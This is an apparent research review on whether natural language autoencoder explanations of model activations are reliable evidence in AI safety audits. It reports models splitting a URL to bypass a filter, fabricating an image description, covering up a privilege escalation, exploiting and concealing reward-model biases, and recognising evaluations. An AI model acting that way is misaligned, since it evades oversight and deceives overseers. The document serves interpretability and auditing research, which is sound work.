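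The quality of the starting summaries is a less convincing explanation. Lek and colleagues used a fairly small open model to write theirs, but Zhang and Turner used Claude, as Anthropic did, and still saw a decline. Small choices in the reward could also contribute. Anthropic applied a logarithm to the reconstruction reward, and informal tests without it produced noticeably better writing at the same FVE.

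The rise is probably real for open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, because two groups found it using different judges and different summaries. Nobody has shown that it happens in larger models. One judge could settle much of the dispute by grading saved versions of the Claude and open-model NLAs from several points in training and reporting separate rates for themes, entities and details.

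## From claims about the text to claims about the model's thinking

The accuracy rates for themes, entities and details all concern claims that the source text can confirm or refute. Auditors usually care more about claims that it can't, such as "the model suspects a test" or "the model plans to mislead the grader". Anthropic announced NLAs under the heading "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which suggests that claims of this kind are what the tool is for. Someone who trusts them because explanations usually get the theme right is relying on an argument like this:

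1. Theme claims about the text are fairly reliable.
2. Claims about the model's thinking come from the same process.
3. Therefore, thematic claims about the model's thinking are fairly reliable.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not make this argument explicitly, and they warn that their accuracy results cover only claims about the input. But they read all explanations as those results suggest, trusting recurring themes more than specific details.

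### Three standards for a claim

A claim can be judged on whether it is true of the source text, whether its content is present in the activation, and whether that content is involved in producing the model's behaviour. It may meet any one of these standards and fail another.

In one case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. "The tool returned 492" is true of the text, but the tool's number did not produce the answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, indicated that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied mainly on that result.

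Another claim fails the source-text test but may well pass the other two. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker. A grader with only the text would have marked this as unsupported, because the prompt gave no good reason to think so. In five transcripts, each with a different language, explanations kept mentioning the language of the eventual reply long before the reply began, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers later found training examples with the prompt translated into English but the reply left in the original language.

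Denamganaï gives a formal account of which claims a monitor can settle. Let $\pi$ be one run of the model, $A(\pi)$ the set of claims that are true of that run, and $X(\pi)$ whatever the monitor reads, such as the transcript or an activation. If the monitor reads $x$, the claims it can settle are

$$A_X(x) = \bigcap \{A(\pi') : X(\pi') = x\}.$$

The material a monitor reads settles a claim if the claim holds in every run that would have given the monitor the same material. A monitor that reads both the transcript and an activation can therefore do better than one that reads only the transcript, but only on claims that the transcript leaves open. The published accuracy rates come entirely from claims that the transcript settles, and nobody needs the tool for those.

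### How reliable theme claims are

The main evidence for the premise about themes is that the text supported 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's theme claims, which leaves about a third unsupported. The researchers measured this rate on ordinary documents, and it may differ on the chats and agent transcripts that auditors mostly read. They also didn't grade the same claims against other documents, so some of the supported claims may describe themes broad enough to fit many texts.

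Auditors look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens rather than relying on single claims, and recurring claims are more often true. Explanations from the released NLAs also let a judge pick a text's true continuation from ten candidates almost every time, which would be hard if they regularly got the subject wrong. It is therefore reasonable to trust recurring themes about a text's subject matter, but this evidence doesn't show whether an explanation is right that the model "suspects" or "plans" something.

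### Whether claims about thinking come from the same process

The verbalizer writes both kinds of claim in the same passage, and the same reconstruction reward applies to both, but it learned them from examples of different quality. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the starting summaries from the text, so it could get the themes right. The instructions also asked it to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text ended, which it could only guess because it had no access to any activation.

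Partly for this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose mostly ordinary documents for the summaries. A web page contains no AI assistant whose motives Opus 4.5 might try to guess, so they think any biases may be more benign. But because about 95% of the training text for the Claude NLAs was of this kind, their verbalizers had little training on situations in which a model might suspect it is being tested or want to deceive someone.

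Even if both kinds of claim did come from exactly the same process, their accuracy could differ because some themes are much rarer than others. Suppose a verbalizer mentions a theme in a share $s$ of the cases where it is present and a share $f$ of the cases where it is absent. If the theme is present in a share $p$ of all activations, the share of mentions that are correct is

$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}.$$

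With $s = 60\%$ and $f = 2\%$, 61% of mentions are correct if the theme is in one activation in 20, but only 13% if it is in one in 200. A plan to deceive is presumably rarer than a topic such as cooking or history. A good verbalizer might compensate by mentioning rare themes more cautiously, which would lower $f$. An auditor could estimate $f$ for a particular claim by running the verbalizer on ordinary transcripts where the claim is very unlikely to be true.

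### Whose knowledge a verbalizer reports

A verbalizer is itself a language model, so it may describe what it has learned rather than what the target model has learned. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two methods for this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* One was a verbalizer trained on LatentQA's questions and answers. The other was Patchscopes, which needs no training and inserts an activation into another run of a model, which then completes a prompt.

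The first test used a standard benchmark of questions such as which currency a country uses. As a baseline, the same model received the original text and the question but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, the LatentQA verbalizer and the baseline both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes 38%. With Ministral-8B, the baseline scored 68%, the verbalizer 61% and Patchscopes 27%. A good score on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that a verbalizer has learned anything from the activations beyond what the text contains.

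To separate the target model's knowledge from that of the LatentQA verbalizer, Li and colleagues invented people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. When the attributes matched what the names suggested, the verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people before training the target, the verbalizer's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. Its answers fitted the unshuffled facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it seems to have recovered each person's name and guessed the attributes from it.

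In a third version, both the people and their attributes were fictional, so no model could guess the attributes from general knowledge. The researchers then varied which model learned these facts. The figures are ranges over the six attributes, with averages in brackets.

| Who learned the fictional facts | LatentQA verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0% | 0% |
| Target and verbalizer | 15–33% (24%) | 18–47% (35%) |
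| Verbalizer only | 12–45% (27%) | 24–50% (37%) |

If the verbalizers' answers had come from the target's knowledge, the last row would contain only zeros. Instead, the verbalizers performed about equally well whether the target had all of the relevant knowledge or none of it.

Some of these scores may be lucky guesses. The tests behind the last two rows had at most ten possible answers for each attribute, and Patchscopes gets one attempt per layer and is scored as correct if any attempt is right. But in the last row, even a lucky guess had to come from the verbalizer, because the target had never seen the fictional answers. The zeros in the first row are harder to interpret, because a simple probe trained on the target's activations was right only 18–38% of the time in the easier test. The activations may not have contained much of this information in a readable form.

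Li and colleagues tested models with about 8 billion parameters and did not test NLAs. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, so the two usually have the same knowledge. This makes errors from mismatched knowledge less likely, but makes it harder to tell whether an explanation draws on the target's knowledge or the verbalizer's.

As a further test, Li and colleagues suggest finding inputs to which the target and the verbalizer respond differently, then checking whether the verbalizer changes its response when it receives the target's activations. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead kept the text and the verbalizer the same and changed the target. They took the four open models with released NLAs and fine-tuned three copies of each to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without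 saying it. They then applied the original NLAs, which had never been trained on the fine-tuned copies.

The prompts that asked for the secret contained none of the three words and were identical for all three copies. At positions in these prompts, 12–25% of the explanations named the copy's own secret word, and at most 2.8% named another copy's word. The text and the verbalizer's own knowledge were the same each time, so neither can explain this difference. NLAs can therefore report something that is in the activation but not in the text. But fine-tuning had made the word important to everything these models did, and a passing suspicion may affect the activations much less.

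### Recovering the text and reasoning from it

A verbalizer might also produce a claim about the target model's thinking by recovering part of the text from the activation and inferring what a model would probably think about it. If the text is an implausible story about an engineer's secrets, the verbalizer could easily guess that "the model suspects a test", whether or not the target suspected anything.

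Li and colleagues showed that this route can work. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to turn activations back into text, then had an ordinary language model answer the benchmark questions from the recovered text. With all the activations at one layer, the answers averaged 64%, the same as the LatentQA verbalizer's. With a single activation, the recovered text was much worse, and the best version averaged about 31%. Zhao and colleagues deliberately designed their tool to use this route.

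Activation oracles' mistakes sometimes reveal the same process. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) sorts wrong answers about secrets by where the words came from. Some repeat a word from the question, such as "secret". Others give a word that was only in the target model's prompt, such as "password", so the oracle must have recovered it from the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that an NLA can't copy out its input, because explanations are shorter than 500 tokens and the training contexts were longer. They also suspect that a verbalizer given one activation is less able to draw new conclusions than a model that can reread the whole text. These points reduce the problem but don't remove it, since a verbalizer may need only the gist of a scenario to guess how a model would interpret it.

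*Building Better Activation Oracles* tests for the problem by giving the oracle activations from identical tokens that follow different earlier passages. If the answers differ, the oracle is using more than those tokens. But the activations may carry information about the earlier passages, so the oracle could be recovering that text rather than describing the model's thinking. Torrielli and colleagues' experiment is a stronger control because it keeps all of the text the same.

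Bazzani and Mossing offer another reply. They looked for facts that Qwen3-8B seems to register but can't report. They asked it for the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen3-8B answered either from the text itself or from NLA explanations of four to eight random activations. It was more accurate with the explanations for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the request. If the explanations contained only a damaged copy of the text, it should have been less accurate with them.

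However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so it contained clues that a capable reader could use. The NLA's training may have taught the verbalizer to take recovered text and draw conclusions that Qwen3-8B doesn't normally state. The result shows that explanations can contain information the target doesn't give when asked, but not that the target had drawn the conclusion before the verbalizer did.

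An auditor can partly check whether an explanation goes beyond the transcript by asking another model to guess, from the transcript alone, what the target was thinking. If that model makes the same claim, the explanation adds little. The claim about Russian is more impressive than a claim about a suspicious scenario because a reader of the English prompt would have little reason to make it.

### Identifying an activation and describing it

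Two papers from October 2026 argue that NLA training gives no assurance about such claims. Denamganaï's argument uses referential games, in which a speaker sends a message about something and a listener has to act on the message. NLA training is a generative game, where the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the explanation and never has to reject an alternative. Oversight is a discriminative game, where a person must decide which of several accounts of one activation is true, such as "the model plans to comply" and "the model plans to deceive".

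Denamganaï conjectures that an NLA could therefore identify activations perfectly and still not show which account is true. The experiment described earlier is consistent with this. The reconstructor always told activations apart, but it did better with original explanations than with versions containing one false claim only slightly more often than not. The 95% interval for that rate, 47% to 73%, includes chance.

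This experiment covered only claims that could be checked against the conversation. Denamganaï regards these as the easy case and concludes that if an NLA fails on them, its results give no evidence that it will succeed on claims about plans and intentions. The paper allows that it might still succeed if activations encode intentions more distinctly than they encode details of the input.

The experiment also depended on the original explanation being true, which is doubtful for this NLA because Lek and colleagues' judge labelled about 93% of its claims unsupported or contradicted. Many of the edits may have replaced one false claim with another. If so, we would expect a result near 50% even from a reconstructor that could distinguish true claims from false ones.

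Denamganaï proposes testing claims about internal states directly by shifting the model's activations towards different personas while leaving the transcript unchanged. The researcher then knows that the states differ, and a monitor that reads only the transcript can do no better than chance at telling them apart.

Šekrst and Geld put the argument in terms of sufficiency and faithfulness. An explanation is sufficient if it contains enough information to recover the activation. It is faithful if it correctly describes the role a state plays in producing the output. Their example of a good test comes from an earlier study of Claude Haiku 3.5, in which researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento",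 which is evidence that the Texas feature had helped produce the original answer.

A reconstructor has no such test. Šekrst and Geld imagine one that recovers only the idea of Texas. It would give the same score to "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State", though only the first hints at how the model reached its answer. In their terms, the score supports the identifying part of an explanation but not the characterizing part.

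The distinction between themes and details also applies to "the model suspects a test". The word "test" may correctly identify what is in the activation, while "suspects" adds a claim about the model's attitude toward it. A verbalizer could produce the same sentence from an activation that encoded only the artificial style of the prompt. So even if themes are reliable, they show at most that the activation has something to do with testing. The suspicion is a detail, which is the kind of content verbalizers most often get wrong.

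Anthropic's advice is to treat an explanation as a hypothesis and check it by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that this works for ordinary behaviour but is least available for hidden goals and strategic deception, where an auditor of a real model has no record of the truth. They propose three conditions for accepting an explanation as evidence:

- **Independence:** an outside test, such as an intervention on the model, must be able to refute it.
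- **Reference:** the report must separate what identifies the activation from what it says the activation does.
- **Stakes:** the standard of proof must rise with the cost of being wrong, and the error rate for checkable claims should serve as a minimum estimate for uncheckable ones.

The first two seem right. The minimum estimate is less secure, because nobody has shown that claims about thinking are wrong at least as often as claims about the text. The argument also concerns what a reconstruction score can be used to show, and an explanation that lacks this support may still be true.

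### Steering with edited explanations

The most direct evidence in favour of NLAs comes from interventions. In the couplet experiment described earlier, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shifted the model's activation along $\Delta = AR(z') - AR(z)$, where $z$ is the original explanation and $z'$ the version about a mouse:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert},$$

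Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift, which applied only at the line break. At strengths of 0.5 or more, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the second line with "rabbit". But the steering fully succeeded only about half the time, and some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Replacing the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. In Opus 4.6, the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

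The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the shift might have just made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of the token that closed the formula, and averaged the resulting shifts over five explanations. Steering with this average made odd answers much more common than steering with a random direction did, and every answer was still a number.

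Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief that came before the choice of number. They also report that the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and that they could not reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the state is causally connected to the choice, but not that it must be a belief. The shift carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt that said even numbers lose points. The state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs.

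Adding "penalty" might change the answer even if the original activation had contained nothing about a reward, just as adding "mouse" might change a rhyme that the model had not yet planned. As a control, researchers could delete the claim about the reward without replacing it and see whether odd numbers return. They could also take the same edit from an unrelated explanation and see whether it works as well. If only the deletion worked, the result would be much better evidence that the original claim was true.

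Even so, the steering results show that the words in an explanation have some connection with what the model uses. Together with the secret-word experiment, they make it reasonable to treat a recurring, unexpected theme as a sign of what the activation contains.

### Explaining why the model acted

The evidence is weakest for claims about causes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tests whether explanations help predict how a model's behaviour will change when someone edits the prompt. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30. A description of the code could be entirely correct and still miss that these names caused the mistake.

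The researchers collected many such edits, some of which changed the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and others by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 read each transcript and estimated whether a proposed edit would make a difference. It did no better when it also had an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. This held for two target models and for predictors from two other companies.

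The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's output identified that part of the prompt as the cause in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues note that the tools sometimes provided useful evidence, but misleading or missing information cancelled out the gains. The same kinds of tools have helped uncover behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into a model, so the negative result may not apply to such behaviours.

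In a simpler setting, Bazzani and Mossing studied what caused a model's answer. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen3-8B got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether the answer changed. A judge then used an NLA explanation to decide whether the mark had influenced the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had earlier asked only whether the marks were on correct options, which is a fact about the text.

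Scores on the influence test stopped improving after the first 100 training iterations, and access to more layers and tokens did not raise them. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, a better verbalizer would not solve the problem, and an auditor who wants to know why a model acted as it did would have to change the prompt or the activation and see what happens.

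## Using partly confabulated explanations in safety audits

A safety audit is a search for dangerous or unwanted behaviour in a model, usually before its release. Auditors use explanations to suggest hypotheses, compare conditions and support findings. Šekrst and Geld want the standard of proof to rise with the seriousness of an error, which differs greatly between these uses. A false hypothesis wastes an investigator's time. A false difference between conditions can make an ineffective safety measure look effective. A false finding can lead a company to release a dangerous model or retrain a harmless one.

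### Suggesting a hypothesis

Explanations that are often wrong can still be worth reading if someone checks what they suggest by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when they investigated why early versions of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in other languages. One prompt that led to a Russian reply mentioned vodka, which might have been the cue. But explanations of activations before that word already referred to Russian, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The persistent references to Russian led them to suspect, and then find, the faulty training data described earlier. The result of the word change and the discovery of the faulty data would both stand even if the NLA were unreliable.

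When the rigged tool returned 492 and Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, some explanations mentioned deception. This would be serious if the model had planned to mislead the user. The mentions appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. Other explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance. The attribution graph supported this, because features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem. But the graph did not directly test the claims about deception.

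A more systematic test was an auditing game, in which researchers give a model a hidden flaw and investigators try to find it. The target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford study. The study supposedly listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An investigating agent succeeded if it discovered that the target knew it was exploiting documented biases.

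Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data. The researchers had not reliably seen agents do so with earlier tools. Typically, an agent got the target to show one of its quirks, ran the NLA over the reply, and found explanations that mentioned "known reward model biases". The NLA started as a copy of the target, which had learned from the invented documents, but the NLA's own training text contained none of them.

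The result depended on the choice of layer. The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the network because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of quirks agents found. It didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining documents, because they found the Oxford study almost immediately.

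Karvonen and colleagues doubt that auditors need an NLA to think of hypotheses. They described the behaviour from four of the NLA case studies to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, whose training data predate the NLA paper, and asked for five possible causes. Both models named the published cause in their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every behaviour, and always guessed it first for the rigged tool.

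This weakens the case studies as evidence that NLAs produce new ideas. However, the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made the causes easier to guess. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one to investigate first, whereas the repeated mentions of Russian pointed to one. And people can't ask for the cause of a behaviour they haven't noticed. Karvonen and colleagues accept scanning many transcripts for unusual explanations as a real use of NLAs.

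### Comparing conditions

A tool with many false alarms can still detect a difference between two conditions if false alarms are about equally common in both. This is the main argument for using explanations to measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, and so look safer than it is.

In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an explanation of its activations contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

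To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each. A grader they had checked by hand decided whether each explanation showed awareness of a test, and they counted a transcript as aware if any of its 50 explanations did. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

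The researchers then tried to change how strongly the model suspected a test. They steered its activations towards or away from the difference between a prompt that announced a test and a matched prompt that didn't. The measured rate moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations in this experiment. They also had Claude make the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a casual request for help with a lab result. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

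These results support using the measure to compare conditions. The researchers don't claim that it is calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model suspected a test 20% of the time.

The comparison can mislead because false alarms may be more common in some kinds of text than in others. The grader counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness (GPQA is a science benchmark), but a verbalizer could write this from the question's format alone. Rewriting the question as a casual message removes that format, so the measured awareness rate could fall even if the model's suspicion stayed the same.

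Suppose the model suspects a test in 10% of transcripts, whichever version of the prompt it reads, and the method detects 60% of these cases. Suppose it also flags 10% of the remaining transcripts in exam format but only 2% of those in casual format. The measured rates are then

$$0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.10 = 15\%, \qquad 0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.02 = 7.8\%.$$

The rate has almost halved with no change in suspicion. Steering is less prone to this problem because the prompt stays the same. But steering adds the concept of a test directly to the activations, so a verbalizer that detected only the concept, and not suspicion, would also pass.

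### The "any of 50 tokens" rule

Flagging a transcript because of a single explanation turns a small error rate into a much larger one. If each explanation has a probability $f$ of being a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the share of harmless transcripts that the rule flags is

$$1 - (1-f)^{50}.$$

A method that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless explanations ($f = 0.1\%$) would flag 4.9% of harmless transcripts. With $f = 1\%$, it would flag 39.5%. The hand check of the grader covered 186 explanations, too few to reliably distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

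Control transcripts are the better guide because they measure how often the whole procedure raises false alarms. Two flags in 50 coding transcripts would correspond to an error rate of about 0.08% per token. But with so few transcripts, the 95% interval for the flagging rate runs from about 1% to 13%, so an evaluation with a rate only slightly above 5% isn't clearly different from the controls. Coding sessions are also poor controls for exam questions or stories about blackmail. The researchers included user traffic with attempted misuse, which is a closer match for some of the evaluations, and found low but nonzero rates in all the deployment traffic.

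The rule can also miss real awareness. If suspicion appears at only 20 of 5,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 will include at least one of them about 18% of the time. Sparse sampling may be one reason the measured rate on the blackmail test was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test. It can't be the only reason, because explanations of tokens right beside those open mentions did not show awareness either.

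Choosing positions more carefully would help. Torrielli and colleagues generated explanations for all 4.7 million tokens in four collections of transcripts and had a judge decide which explanations described the threat an auditor was looking for. On three of the collections, reading only the explanations at the 5% of positions that a simple model picked from the structure of the chat was about 96% as successful as reading them all.

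### Evidence for a finding

The argument for using explanations as evidence is that some questions have no better source. A transcript can show that a model broke a rule, but often not whether it knew it was breaking one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports several findings of this kind. Simple classifiers first flagged concerning transcripts from training. A Claude-based investigator then used an NLA to look for conflicts between the model's internal state and its stated reasoning in these and other transcripts of misbehaviour.

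In one test, Mythos 5 had instructions not to access the internet, and a filter rejected its first attempt to fetch a web address. Its visible reasoning described the next step as checking whether the network was reachable. It then split the address into pieces that the filter would not recognise. Explanations at the tokens where it did this described a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". In another test, Mythos 5 described an image in detail even though a placeholder had replaced it. Explanations repeatedly described the content as fabricated.

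The card warns that NLAs can hallucinate and that Anthropic does not treat their output as a reliable account of the model's thoughts. By itself, an explanation indicates only that the model associates its situation with certain concepts, not that it is reasoning about or acting on them. But some of the card's findings claim more than this. For example, explanations of one refusal suggested that the user might be testing the model, and the card concludes that the model "internally recognized the task as a compliance test". It adds that the example can't show whether this suspicion contributed to the refusal.

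The best-supported parts of these findings don't need the NLA. Anyone can read in the transcript that the model split the address or described an image it had not received. The NLA's explanations add the claim that the model knew what it was doing, but a verbalizer could have inferred this from the gist of the transcript. The same applies to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which exploited a weakness to gain extra privileges and then removed the evidence. According to Bazzani and Mossing, explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection, which most readers would also guess.

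The investigator searched for conflicts between the explanations and the model's stated reasoning. False claims in explanations also produce such conflicts, so a large enough search will find some even if the model is hiding nothing. Running the same search on ordinary transcripts would show how many to expect.

Agreement between several Claude-based tools does not fully solve this problem. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026), an essay on an earlier model, argues that when most evaluators come from one model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. An investigator and a verbalizer that are both versions of Claude could easily interpret an ambiguous transcript the same way.

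### Why the auditing game and CHIVE can both be right

The strongest evidence against relying on explanations to identify causes comes from the prompt-edit experiments described earlier, which used a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). Three of CHIVE's four authors also worked on the original NLA paper, so unfamiliarity with the tool probably doesn't explain the poor result.

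Karvonen and colleagues measured how often a predictor ranked an edit that changed behaviour above one that didn't. For Gemma-3-27B, Opus 4.8 did this 81.4% of the time from the transcript alone and 80.8% with the NLA. GPT-5.5 went from 81.9% to 81.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 79.3% to 65.4%.

Reading the explanations changed some of Opus 4.8's answers, usually to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

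The NLA's output stated the cause for three of the 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the 0.6% mentioned earlier. Checking every token, rather than only the ones the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Weaker hints were more common, but they mostly repeated patterns already visible in the transcript.

In the auditing game, unlike in CHIVE, an agent had to notice something unusual that training had put into the model. This could appear in explanations of prompts that didn't mention it. For example, a reference to reward-model bias stands out in an explanation of an omelette recipe. In CHIVE, the cause was a feature of the prompt, such as a variable's name, and the predictor could already see both the cause and the behaviour. It lacked only the connection between them, which the explanations rarely supplied. Agents in the game could also question the target and test their ideas,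 rather than only read as CHIVE's predictors did.

An NLA can be good at revealing unexpected content, such as "Russian" when the prompt is in English, but poor at identifying causes. With the rigged tool, both numbers were visible in the transcript, but comparing their influence on the answer required an attribution graph.

Neither result settles how well NLAs will perform in a real audit. The narrow training used in auditing games tends to leave clear traces in activations, and a goal that developed gradually during ordinary training might leave fainter ones. CHIVE covered only behaviours whose causes can be isolated by editing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues regard its result as a bad sign for harder questions, such as whether a model acted differently because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested.

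### When the detail matters and the theme misleads

A safety audit may depend on a detail, so "trust themes, not details" is more reasonable advice for someone who only wants to know what a text is about. In the secret-word study by Torrielli and colleagues, explanations contained the hidden word at 14–27% of positions, and an auditor who ignored details would have missed it. In the auditing game, some explanations named the Oxford study, which would give an auditor with access to the training data an exact term to search for.

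The value of a claim as evidence depends on how often it would appear if it were false. On identical prompts, the explanations named a model's own secret word at 12% or more of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. If an auditor thought two secret words equally likely, a single explanation that named one of them would raise its probability to at least

$$\frac{0.12}{0.12 + 0.028} = 81\%.$$

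In CHIVE, a judge found at least one hint of the proposed cause for 47% of claims whose edit mattered and for 30% of the others. Starting from even odds, finding such a hint raises the probability that the edit mattered to only $0.47/(0.47+0.30) = 61\%$. An exact word can therefore be much better evidence than a vague theme, even if most exact words in explanations are wrong.

This reasoning requires a control. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for secret words by giving an NLA the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's. This worked for most words, but the NLA mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for models with various secret words. Someone who tested only the model whose secret was "book" would have counted a success, even though the result was little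 evidence that the NLA had detected the secret.

Themes can also mislead. In one of CHIVE's examples, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma-3-27B looked up the channel "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and when the researchers changed that setting, the behaviour disappeared. Yet explanations of Gemma's activations at that name often described giving examples of famous streamers, which was plausible because xQc is one. The predictor had leaned towards the right answer but moved to the wrong one after reading the explanations.

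Even when an explanation's theme is correct, it can distract an auditor from a more important detail. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested models that had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow data, such as risky financial advice. NLA explanations typically opened with a genre label, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned financial advice only in passing, if at all. An AI investigator mistook the recurring labels for the main finding. Its reports averaged 2.67 out of 5 with the NLA and 3.18 with an activation oracle, while an investigator that could only question the models averaged 1.80.

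### Repetition as a check

Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more often true, and auditors give them more weight. A summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, *White-Box Interpretability*, reports that consistent mentions of a concept across positions counted as "solid evidence". These mentions are weaker evidence than independent ones would be, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information and the same verbalizer, with the same tendencies, describes them all. The story about famous streamers recurred, as did "book" and the genre labels.

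The table compares the "any of 50" rule with one that requires at least three mentions. In each row, 1% of all explanations of harmless transcripts are false alarms, but the rows differ in how those false alarms are spread out.

| Where the false alarms occur | Flagged by any of 50 | Flagged by at least 3 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at 1% of tokens in every transcript | 39.5% | 1.4% |
| At 10% of tokens, in one transcript out of 10 | 9.9% | 8.9% |
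| At every token, in one transcript out of 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Requiring three mentions removes nearly all false flags if errors are independent, but almost none if certain kinds of text repeatedly provoke the same error. Real errors are probably a mixture of isolated ones, caused by random variation in wording, and clusters, caused by a misleading theme.

Requiring a detail to appear in several explanations can also discard true details. Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations mentioned a secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. In another test, they gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and it invented a result. Explanations from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to suggest that the model was making it up. Requiring three mentions would be reasonable for detecting the invention but could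 miss the secret word.

Repetition of a claim is more informative when the contexts have less in common. An auditor can reword the prompt, remove the cue that might have led to the claim, or try an NLA trained from different starting summaries. The "champagne" test was a check of this kind, although it used the model's reply rather than more explanations.

### What an audit report should include

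An audit that relies on explanations should report the following:

1. **Accuracy on similar text.** Give the accuracy of theme, entity and detail claims separately, with the number of claims at each level, for transcripts like those in the audit rather than for ordinary documents.
2. **The extent of the search.** State how many transcripts and tokens the auditors examined, how they chose them, and what rule they used to flag a transcript. They should fix the rule before they see the results.
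3. **Control transcripts.** Apply the same procedure to harmless transcripts with a similar format and subject, and report how many it flags.
4. **An independent check of any detail the finding relies on.** This could be a change to the prompt, a search of the training data, a probe or an intervention on the activations.

The controls have to be close matches. One of the collections studied by Torrielli and colleagues contains attacks that people wrote to hijack a model that had been told to protect an access code. The judge decided that 68–86% of all explanations were about the threat, but explanations met this criterion even when the model was not under attack and was simply obeying its instructions.

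The audit also needs enough controls. If none of $n$ controls is flagged, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, so showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 clean transcripts. At 50 explanations per transcript, that is 15,000 explanations.

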